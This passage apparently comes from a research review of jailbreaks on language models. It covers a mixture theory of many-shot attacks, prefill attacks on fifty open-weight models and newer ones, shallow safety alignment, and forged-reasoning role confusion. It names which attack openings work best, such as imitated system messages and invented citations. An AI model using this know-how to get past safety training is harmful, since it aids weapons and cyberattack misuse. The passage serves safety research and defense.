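The appendix shows that the two experiments formatted their prompts differently, which complicates these results. In the first, Wolf and colleagues separated the bad statements with plain line breaks, because the chat model resisted the bad text in that format and could stand in for P₊. In the second, they used the tags that mark a user's turn, and the same model gave way. A mixture can account for this if the tags themselves carry much of the evidence, but β then measures the format as well as the content. Zhan and colleagues' forged turns worked much better with real control tokens than with look-alikes,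 which also suggests that the format matters.

### Whether a real model is such a mixture

Any distribution over texts can be split into two parts, for instance by the source of the training data. The theorem also assumes that one part behaves badly after every prompt, which is a more demanding condition. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with a 1% chance, independently of the others. This model sometimes behaves badly, but no prompt makes that more likely. It has no consistently bad part, because the chance of ten bad sentences in a row is 10⁻²⁰ and keeps shrinking with length, so a part made up only of bad sentences would have a weight of zero.

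Real models respond to their prompts, but they can also quote a hostile speaker and then return to their own voice. A part that can switch back like this breaks the second condition. Chat training raises another doubt, because it mostly adjusts the model's replies to given prompts, whereas the odds formula depends on the probability each part assigns to the prompt itself.

Wolf and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for two parts. Across 100 traits, a simple classifier could tell good statements from bad ones with about 95% accuracy using only the activations of a small Llama model. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) fitted clusters to the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both images and text, under different sets of examples. After a penalty for complexity, two clusters fit the data better than one,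 three or four. Both results show that the models represent good and bad behaviour differently, but they could do so without mixing two fixed distributions.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, checked more directly whether behaviour changes as Bayes' rule predicts. They trained small models on text from five artificial sources, so the data really were a mixture. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted the models' later behaviour from the first 5% of each curve with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the best alternative. But on seven real chat models, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

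They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In their fits, chat training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back, which is consistent with an α that is small but never reaches zero. They conclude that such training changes little besides the starting probability, which is in some tension with the conjecture that it also raises β.

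In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude that it is not. They studied data whose order carries no information. On such data, a Bayesian learner's average prediction shouldn't drift as it generates more of the data itself. The models met this condition over short runs, but their uncertainty differed from that of a Bayesian reference model. Ordinary text does depend on order, so the finding doesn't refute the mixture assumption, but it is a reason not to take exact Bayesian updating for granted.

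*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its theorem assumes that an attacker can move the model's output distribution a limited distance towards harmful answers, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive the attacker's power from the mixture. Under this assumption, a successful prompt probably exists unless the model's answers are concentrated in an extremely safe region. The theorem does not predict how long the prompt must be.

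### When α is zero or very small

If α is zero, the starting odds are zero, and no finite amount of evidence can change them. The required length is then infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This can happen even though a language model gives every token some positive probability, which means no behaviour is strictly impossible. For example, the model that errs at random gives every bad sentence a positive probability but has no consistently bad part.

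A very small α could protect a model in practice if the necessary prompt didn't fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. At 0.5 nats per sentence, a window of 1,000 sentences holds 500 nats, so α would have to be under about 10⁻²¹⁶ to keep the odds below 9 to 1. Wolf and colleagues estimate that α for the Llama models is between roughly one in 66 million and one in ten trillion.

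The context window also limits how much evidence of good behaviour a model can use. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect* (2023) is an essay on the idea that training a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. A commenter on the essay argued that good conduct is evidence against the bad character only while that conduct remains in the window, so the odds of the bad character never fall to zero and the model should be expected to switch to it in a long enough run.

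### New sentences and exact repeats

The 23-sentence calculation counts 0.5 nats for every sentence, which is plausible only if every sentence is new. The evidence in a sentence depends on its probability given everything before it. Once a sentence has appeared, both parts give a copy high probability, because each is a model of text and repeated text is easy to predict. The ratio P₋/P₊ for the copy is then close to one, so the copy adds almost no evidence. If the first appearance supplied 0.5 nats and each copy half as much as the one before, endless repetition would supply only 1 nat in total, far less than the 11.4 needed.

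Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, as long as the total evidence grows without limit. The prompt may need to be much longer, though. If n sentences supplied 0.5√n nats of evidence in total instead of 0.5n, reaching odds of 9 to 1 would take 521 sentences.

A declining rate also fits measurements. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist. They modelled the log-odds of a matching answer as a starting value plus evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples. Adding a vector to the model's activations shifted the starting value, much as a change in α would. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation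 of 0.98 on data left out of the fit. However, Bigelow and colleagues had chosen tasks they expected the model to learn almost completely within 128 examples, and most answers were a plain yes or no.

Zhang and colleagues account for repetition in the odds formula by subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar examples. In their tests, the same number of harmful examples worked better when they covered more categories of harm. In text attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, success rose from 26% with one category to 42% with eight. The penalty can't be accurate for long runs of copies, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of examples. If each example added 0.5 nats of evidence and each pair subtracted 0.05, the total would peak at around ten copies and return to zero at 21.

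Exact repetition can still be effective. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) filled the context of several Llama models with copies of a single question and answer, which weakened refusal even when the example was harmless. In the mixture model, a harmless example should favour the well-behaved part or make no difference, so at least some of repetition's effect must have another cause.

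## Writing the start of the model's answer: tests on fifty open-weight models

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it, whereas prefix injection and the long prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof leave the whole answer to the model. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models. Most of the models gave harmful answers to nearly every request under at least one of the openings. FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute where they work, has since found the same weakness in two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

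### Definition and early experiments

Let x stand for everything up to and including the response marker, and o for the k tokens of the prefill. Since sampling starts only at token k + 1, the probability of the rest of the answer is

P(rest | x, o) = P(yₖ₊₁ | x, o) × P(yₖ₊₂ | x, o, yₖ₊₁) × … × P(y_T | x, o, yₖ₊₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This product leaves out P(o | x), so the model can't resist by starting its answer another way, as it can under prefix injection. It may still refuse after the opening, so a prefill makes compliance likely but not certain. A prefill works best when alignment is shallow, because safety training then has little effect on what the model writes after the opening.

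Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested such openings on safety-trained open models and concluded that the results raised concerns about releasing models openly. Struppek and colleagues credit them with first showing that simple prefills work on open-weight models. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined prefills with an automated search for text to add to the end of the request. The search needed no access to the model's internals. Other researchers later used language models to refine the openings, or tried to defend against them with further training and examples in the prompt. Most of these studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of opening, so it was hard to tell whether a low success rate on one model meant that the model was robust or that the opening was poor.

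### How the fifty models were tested

The 50 models came from six developers: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Thirteen were base models with no chat training. The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The simplest kind of opening was a generic agreement to help. Other kinds expressed agreement while naming the request, imitating a system message, citing an invented publication or announcing a set of instructions. Some used another language or garbled spelling. A language model with its refusals removed wrote the openings for 20 of the 23 kinds, using one example of each. A short program produced the other three kinds by distorting ordinary agreements. Each kind had five variants per request, for a total of 115 openings per request and 20,585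 per model.

Two other models judged the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated how much an answer would help with the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 5, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified the answer as harmful or not. Neither judge was given the prefill, so a harmful-sounding prefill could not count as a success by itself. Struppek and colleagues converted both results to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted an attempt as successful if the lower score was at least 0.8. This required a rating of 4 or 5 from gpt-oss-safeguard and a verdict of "harmful" from Qwen3Guard.

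Requiring both judges to agree that the same answer was harmful made a large difference for some models. Without prefill, Qwen3Guard alone flagged a harmful answer from Qwen3-Next Instruct for 70% of requests. The figure fell to 7% when both judges had to agree.

They summarized the results in two ways:

- The best-kind rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the five variants of a kind succeeded, using whichever kind did best on that model.
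- The any-kind rate is the share of requests for which at least one of all 115 openings succeeded.

For comparison, they sent each request 115 times without a prefill and divided the answers into 23 groups of five. The best group is the baseline for the best kind of prefill, and all 115 answers together are the baseline for the any-kind rate. Extra attempts raise success rates even without a prefill, so both conditions need the same number of tries to isolate the prefill's effect. The table gives the results for six large, recent models on ClearHarm.

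| Model | No prefill, best group of five | No prefill, all 115 tries | Prefill, best kind | Prefill, any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (May 2025 version) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |

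Kimi-K2-Thinking shows the effect most clearly. Repeating each request 115 times without a prefill produced a harmful answer to only 9% of the requests, while at least one prefill worked on every request. DeepSeek-R1 eventually answered most of the requests without a prefill, so adding one made less difference.

The results were similar on StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 requests that includes disinformation, hate and ordinary crime. The any-kind rates for the same six models ranged from 80% to 97%. DeepSeek-R1 refused direct requests from this set much more consistently. It gave harmful answers to 22% of them over all 115 tries, compared with 83% on the previous set, but its any-kind rate under prefills was still 90%. How well a model refuses direct requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a prefill.

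### Which openings worked

Generic agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over the six models, even though success with any of five variants counted. Agreement that named the request averaged 47.1%. Imitating a system message that approved the request worked best, averaging 73.7%, followed by invented citations at 67.5% and openings that announced a set of instructions at 67.3%.

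These averages come from six recent models and may not hold for the other 44. They suggest that the standard example of a prefill, a "Sure" that commits the model to answering, accounts for only a small part of the danger. Struppek and colleagues found that openings that referred to the topic consistently worked better than generic ones. After a generic agreement, the model can still reinterpret the request harmlessly or begin its next sentence with "However". An opening that names the subject leaves less room for this.

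Naming the topic isn't enough, though. One of the three least successful kinds of opening named it while claiming that the user had a legitimate purpose. Such a claim comments on the request without beginning to answer it, which may leave the model freer to refuse. Openings with reversed words, scattered punctuation or emojis also did badly. Disguised text can help an attack when it's in the user's message, as Base64 did for Wei and colleagues, but at the start of the answer it seems mostly to hinder the attack, perhaps because the model has to continue text unlike most of its training documents.

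The ranking also varied between models. An agreement in another language, for instance, worked particularly well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking. A single kind of opening would therefore give quite different results on different models, and a developer who tested only that kind could easily be misled. Generic agreement is the obvious choice for a quick test, but it would have made most of these models look much safer than they were.

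Openings fitted to one model worked better overall than general-purpose ones and took little work to write. The success rates for general-purpose openings therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve, especially against the models that best resisted those openings.

### Model size and safety training

Larger models were generally no harder to attack. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the any-kind rate was 97% for both the one-billion-parameter and the 405-billion-parameter chat models. Rates in the DeepSeek-R1 family ranged from 95% to 99%.

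Larger Llama 3.1 models were better at refusing direct requests, but prefilling removed nearly all of that advantage. Without a prefill, the best group of five answers was harmful for 67% of requests at 8 billion parameters, 36% at 70 billion and 24% at 405 billion. With the most effective kind of prefill, the rates were 93%, 93% and 91%.

But any-kind rates this close to 100% can hide differences between models. In the Qwen3 family, with the opening placed in the model's reasoning, the any-kind rate stayed between 90% and 98% across all sizes, while the best-kind rate fell from 82% for the smallest model to 55% at 14 billion parameters and 53% at 30 billion, then returned to 82% at 32 billion. An attacker limited to one kind of opening would have noticed these differences, although they don't follow size in any simple way. In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, larger models were more vulnerable,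 with any-kind rates rising from 70% to 78% to 84%. That family has only three models, so the trend may be due to how Alibaba trained each one rather than to size.

Prefills sharply raised the best-kind rate for the 13 base models, for example from 34% to 89% for Qwen3-Base 14B and from 43% to 88% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These models never had safety training, which complicates the usual explanation that a prefill works by getting past a trained refusal. Over 115 tries there was little left to gain, since most base models gave a harmful answer to over 85% of the requests without a prefill.

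A base model given a question may add more questions, change the subject or reply vaguely. Prefilling the start of an answer makes a detailed answer more likely, whether or not the subject is harmful. This could also explain some of a prefill's effect on chat models, because the judges required detailed help and a model can fail to provide it without refusing. It probably explains less of the effect in the chat models that refused nearly every direct request. The experiment can't exactly separate this effect from that of preventing refusals, because base models also learn some refusals from web text.

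### Openings placed in the reasoning

With reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually put the prefill at the start of the chain of thought. They also tested several of these models by skipping the reasoning and putting the prefill at the start of the reply.

When an opening placed in the reasoning succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful material usually appeared in the reasoning itself, and the model often then refused in its reply. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organized instructions or code. This is the right way to count for someone running the model at home, who can read all of its output. If a service hides the reasoning from its users, the same output might do no harm, so the rates would overstate the risk there.

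OpenAI's GPT-OSS models responded differently. With openings in its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B had an any-kind rate of only 25%. The model usually noted briefly why the request was not allowed, then refused. Without the reasoning stage, the any-kind rate was 100%. The next table compares GPT-OSS-120B with two other models, using all 115 tries in every column.

| Model | Reasoning kept, no prefill | Reasoning kept, prefill | Reasoning skipped, no prefill | Reasoning skipped, prefill |
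|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1% | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 98% | 9% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (May 2025 version) | 83% | 99% | 14% | 94% |

In the columns without a prefill, reasoning has opposite effects in different models. Skipping it made GPT-OSS-120B far more likely to give a harmful answer at some point, which fits with a model that uses its reasoning to check whether a request is allowed. Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-R1 became much safer without reasoning, probably because they disclosed most of the harmful material there. With a prefill, those two models were highly vulnerable with or without reasoning.

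An attacker can't always make a model skip its reasoning. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly reasoned anyway. Qwen3-Next Thinking was also the most resistant of the six recent models in the main comparison, with an any-kind rate of 75% and a best-kind rate of 32%.

Those figures depend heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. At least one prefill succeeded on 96% of the requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking by gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts alone, and on all of them by Qwen3Guard's. The judges often flagged different answers, which lowered the combined figure. For GPT-OSS-120B with prefills in its reasoning, the two judges gave 40% and 84%. Even the higher figure is below the 100% recorded when the model skipped its reasoning, so its resistance looks real. A good part of Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent advantage may come from disagreement between the judges.

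### Whether the answers were any good

A forced opening might also make a model less capable. Struppek and colleagues checked this with harmless questions from two standard tests, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). They adapted each kind of opening to the questions and measured how often the models still answered correctly.

GPT-OSS-120B solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems without a prefill. When it had to skip its reasoning and continue from a prefilled opening, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of opening. The score fell by 17.4 points with the imitation system message, which was the most effective kind of attack on average. It fell by 33.9 points with openings that announced a set of instructions and by 37.7 points with invented citations. On the science questions, the score fell by an average of 14.8 points.

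Most of this loss probably comes from skipping the reasoning. The two Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning stage when given the same kinds of opening, and they did about as well on the mathematics problems as before, except when the opening garbled the text or started a piece of code. The loss therefore depends on where the attacker puts the opening. On GPT-OSS, general-purpose openings worked best in the same place where they most reduced the model's ability, although openings fitted to the model reduced it less.

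How much protection that offers depends on the request. The ClearHarm requests mostly call for facts, which a model can often recall without reasoning at length. Struppek and colleagues did not test specialized technical problems, where a loss of 30 points in mathematical ability could matter more. They relied on automated judges, and a manual check of some verdicts found a few errors in both directions. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would have required sensitive expertise, but they expect most of them to be correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

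They also compared prefills with another attack on open-weight models, editing the parameters so that the model stops refusing. People usually do this by removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. With five tries per request, the edited versions of Qwen3-Next Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 78%, 92% and 98% of the requests. The unedited models reached about the same rates under prefills, but only when the attacker could try all 115 openings.

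OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the answers from each pair of models for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the edited versions' answers better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. The researchers had picked the most helpful answer to each request from each side, which favours prefills because they had many more attempts to choose from. This could explain some of their lead on GPT-OSS-120B, but they lost on Qwen3-Next despite the advantage. Editing the parameters is therefore the better way to get detailed answers from those models, though prefilling takes much less work.

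### Later tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 through the developer's official API, which avoided the need to host the model. The requests covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them when asked directly. With a prefill, 99.6% of the attacks succeeded.

Attacks through the prompt worked just as well. One that used only the user's message succeeded every time, and another that also used the system message succeeded 99.6% of the time. The first was a publicly shared prompt written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it took about 15 minutes to apply, whereas the prefill took about 150 minutes to develop. Blocking prefills would therefore have done little to protect this model, because anyone who could send it a message could use easier methods. According to FAR.AI,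 the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under attack, unlike GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning skipped.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (November 9, 2026) reported a similar contrast for Moonshot AI's newest open-weight model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a prefill, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every area they tested.

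They used the same short text for every request. The February study used new openings for each request, and its generic agreements, which named no subject, mostly failed. The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a fixed opening can be very effective, so the generic agreements must have failed more because of their content than because they were the same each time. A fixed text is also easier to share. Once one person has found it, others can attach it to any request, and the developer can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

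The two Kimi results are hard to compare because the requests were different, and Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 9% of requests when it had 115 chances at each, whereas the 0.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a share of direct requests. Still, both models refused nearly all direct requests and complied with nearly all of them under a suitable prefill. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more training after pretraining, according to Kimi's announcement. That extra training did not make the model keep refusing when someone else had written the start of its answer.

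Prefill attacks can do more harm as open models improve. In February, Struppek and colleagues noted that open-weight models were still less capable than the best closed ones, which limited this harm, but warned that the gap might narrow. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a single benchmark, reported by the developer, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, a model near that level can do considerably more for an attacker than the ones in the February study.

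### Prefill tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic no longer accepts prefills from API users on its recent Claude models, but it still measures their effect. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills and harmful system prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also says the model resists misuse better and takes risky actions on its own initiative less often.

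This result comes from the card's alignment assessment, so it is a different kind of evidence from the ClearHarm rates. In the FAR.AI studies, a user wants something harmful and the prefill gets the model to provide it. A prefill can also test the model's own conduct without any harmful request. A tester might start an agent's message with a false statement that it has run all the checks on a piece of software, and see whether the model maintains the claim or corrects it. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

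Refusal rates and misaligned behaviour don't always change together. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but did slightly worse in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The regression in Sonnet 5 therefore shows that susceptibility to prefills can get slightly worse while most other measures of alignment improve, but not that the model would answer more harmful requests under a prefill. Similarly, the larger Llama models refused direct requests more often but didn't resist prefills any better.

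## Why refusal depends on the first few words of the answer

Prefills work because safety training mainly changes what a model predicts for the first few tokens of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called the pattern shallow safety alignment. If they are right, a model that gets past those tokens without refusing will continue much as its base version would. Their evidence comes from two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, whose base and chat versions are both public.

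### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

To find where in an answer safety training has its effect, Qi and colleagues gave the base and aligned versions of a model the same request and the same partial answer, then compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in Wolf and colleagues' proof:

D = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln(P_aligned(v) / P_base(v))

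The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In an invented example, only two words can come first. The aligned model assigns 0.98 to the refusing word and 0.02 to the complying word, while the base model assigns them 0.10 and 0.90, so the divergence is about 2.2 nats. If the aligned model later splits 0.70 to 0.30 between two words and the base model splits 0.65 to 0.35, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats.

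Aligned models rarely write harmful answers, so the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a test set that covers 11 kinds of misuse. At position 20, for example, both the aligned and base versions of a model have read the request and 19 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the two versions' predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next words much as the base model does.

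A low KL divergence curve doesn't rule out recovery, though. If an aligned model had a 2% chance at every token of breaking off to refuse, and a base model had a 0.01% chance, the divergence at each position would be about 0.09 nats. That is hard to see beside a peak of 2.2, yet the aligned model would break off within 100 tokens 87% of the time. KL divergence also counts changes of tone and style. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found a similar decline in newer Llama models by looking at tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Many of those tokens were harmless on their own. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change in Llama version.

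Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, so they help to separate the effect of where a token appears from the effect of when it is written. *A2D* (2025) measured the divergence at each step of writing in two such models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5. It was high in the earliest steps and soon faded, whichever order the models used. The effect seems to be tied to the tokens a model writes first, which in ordinary language models are also the first words of the answer.

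### Starting with a refusal, or with harm

The chat models usually refused with the same few opening words. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with openings like these. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

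| Opening given to the base model | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the base models were about as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without a supplied opening. Base models are trained on web text that includes many refusals, and people who begin by declining seldom go on to do what they declined. A developer could therefore get most of a chat model's visible safety just by making the model likely to start with a refusal, though these results don't show that training actually works this way.

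Evidence that refusal depends on the first few words of the answer comes from a test in which researchers gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1% after five tokens, but only to 57.0% after 40. The other 43% may not have been harmful because some safety training reaches deeper into the answer. The model may also often fail to continue the answer well, since even the base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests.

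They also fine-tuned the chat model, or trained it further, on 100 harmful answers. Six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the start of the answer. The researchers then repeated the attack with a penalty for moving away from the original predictions, which was strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Protecting the first few positions preserved most of the refusals, as one would expect if safety depends on those positions. The penalty would not help against a prefill, which skips them.

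### Why later tokens teach the model less

Qi and colleagues suggest that training never covers the situation a prefill creates, where the answer has already begun harmfully. People who write example replies don't start to give harmful help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these nearly always begin with a refusal, the model is unlikely to be penalized for what it would do after a harmful start.

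This can't be the whole explanation, because direct preference optimization (DPO), another common method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the rejected one can be a complete harmful answer. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an account that also covers DPO, starting from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. In their formal version, for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

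The argument then has four steps:

1. A model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small increase in its score raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version: past t_c, the matrix of all such rates has a norm (a measure of overall size) below √(2ε).
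2. Training changes the parameters, and the parameters affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the scores change at a rate of at most C as the parameters move, the late probabilities change at a rate below C√(2ε).
3. An update adds up contributions from all the tokens of an answer. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is exactly 1 − p. An opening word with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while a late word at 0.99 gets 0.01. The same bound limits the late contributions in DPO, for the preferred and the rejected answer alike.
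4. The first update therefore leaves the late predictions almost as certain as before, so the second update changes them little as well. The certainty weakens slightly each time, but if the updates are small enough, the final model still differs from the base model mainly before t_c.

The fourth step applies equally to a harmful answer that has already begun. Training has barely changed how the model continues such an answer, so after a prefill the model continues roughly as the base model would.

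### How well the evidence fits

Lyu and colleagues measured the probability of each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers, using the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off at around 0.5. They think this supports a weaker form of their assumption, since ordinary text can usually continue in several good ways.

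But the softer form weakens the proof considerably. If late tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the average push on each is also 0.5, about half the push on a very unlikely opening word. In a refusal with 200 late tokens, those tokens would then supply far more total push than the opening. The conclusion could still be true, because many of these pushes may cancel out or affect only how the model words a refusal it has already begun, but near-certainty would then not be the main reason. The theorem also requires smaller steps as the number of updates grows, so it covers only training that moves the parameters a limited total distance.

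The fine-tuning attack offers more direct evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on harmful answers, the first few tokens had by far the largest errors and gradients, so they contributed most to the model's updates. The third step predicts this pattern, although here the training was removing refusals instead of adding them.

Autoregressive consistency also predicts that a model will continue harmful text wherever it appears in an answer, whether at the start or in the middle of a refusal. To test this, Lyu and colleagues cut refusals at random points, added a short piece of a harmful answer and had the model continue. They used Llama 2 7B Chat after further training on plain refusals. A 25-token piece led to harmful answers 76.6% of the time when it came partway through a refusal and 75.3% when it came at the start. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%.

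A long refusal therefore gave no protection against the harmful text that followed it. This is hard to explain if safety depends only on the first few tokens, because those tokens were a refusal. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training that deepens refusal helps but is incomplete. Their own consistency principle is also incomplete, because the interrupted answer contains both a refusal and harmful text, and consistency alone doesn't determine which the model will follow. The results suggest that the model usually follows the most recent text, even when it is much shorter.

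### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) looks at how an answer takes shape as the model writes it. The paper defines a critical window as a short stretch of generation in which some feature of the output becomes settled. One can find the window by deleting the end of a finished text and having the model write it again. A story about a cat will probably stay about a cat if the cut comes late, but it may become one about a dog if the cut removes the first mention of the animal. The window lies between those two cuts.

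For jailbreaks, Li and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, much as Wolf and colleagues did for long prompts, but the evidence for each mode comes from the first words of the answer. If the harmful mode has a weight of 2%, and an opening has a probability of 0.5 in that mode and 0.001 in the safe one, that opening raises the odds of the harmful mode from 1:49 to about 10:1. Because the safe mode nearly always starts by refusing, a few tokens are enough to tell the modes apart, so the window in which this happens is at the start of the answer.

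Their theorem states how clearly the modes must separate. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose this distance between the openings of the two modes is at least 1 − ε². If one keeps the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model rewrite the rest, the result differs from the harmful mode by at most

ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

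where W is the weight of the safe mode divided by that of the harmful mode. In the example W is 49 and the bound is about 36ε. The rarer the harmful mode, the more distinctive its opening has to be before the theorem guarantees a harmful continuation.

Li and colleagues found these windows in mathematics and reasoning problems, where they often coincided with a model's mistakes, but didn't measure them in harmful answers. The best evidence for a window in jailbreaks is still the prefill curve of Qi and colleagues, which rose 42 points over the first five tokens and 15 over the next 35. The theory predicts a jump followed by a plateau, but if the modes were cleanly separated, the plateau should be close to 100% rather than the 57% they found.

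Windows can also come later. In one of the paper's examples, Claude stopped coding during a demonstration and began to look at pictures of Yellowstone. The two modes were indistinguishable until it turned to the pictures. A harmful passage placed in the middle of a refusal may also open a late window, though the simple model doesn't describe an answer that mixes the two modes, because it assumes that safe and harmful modes have almost no text in common.

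### Whether the model takes the opening for its own

Another explanation is that a model might go along with a prefill because it can't distinguish the prefill from its own writing, which is what normally follows the response marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found a closely related failure, in which models identified the source of a passage mostly by how it sounded, even when the control tokens around it gave a different source.

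The main experiment put forged reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own chain of thought, in the user's message. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5, gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests. With it, they gave harmful answers to about 60% on average, and the rates for the GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), but style mattered a great deal. Success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the phrasing characteristic of the target model's reasoning.

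To see how the models represented this text, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in the control tokens for five roles, including user, tool and reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the wording was the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the control tokens. In a conversation about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This probability was 83% when all the control tokens were removed and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as a user message. Across 626 forgeries, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group the classifier rated least likely to be reasoning and 90% of the time in the group it rated most likely.

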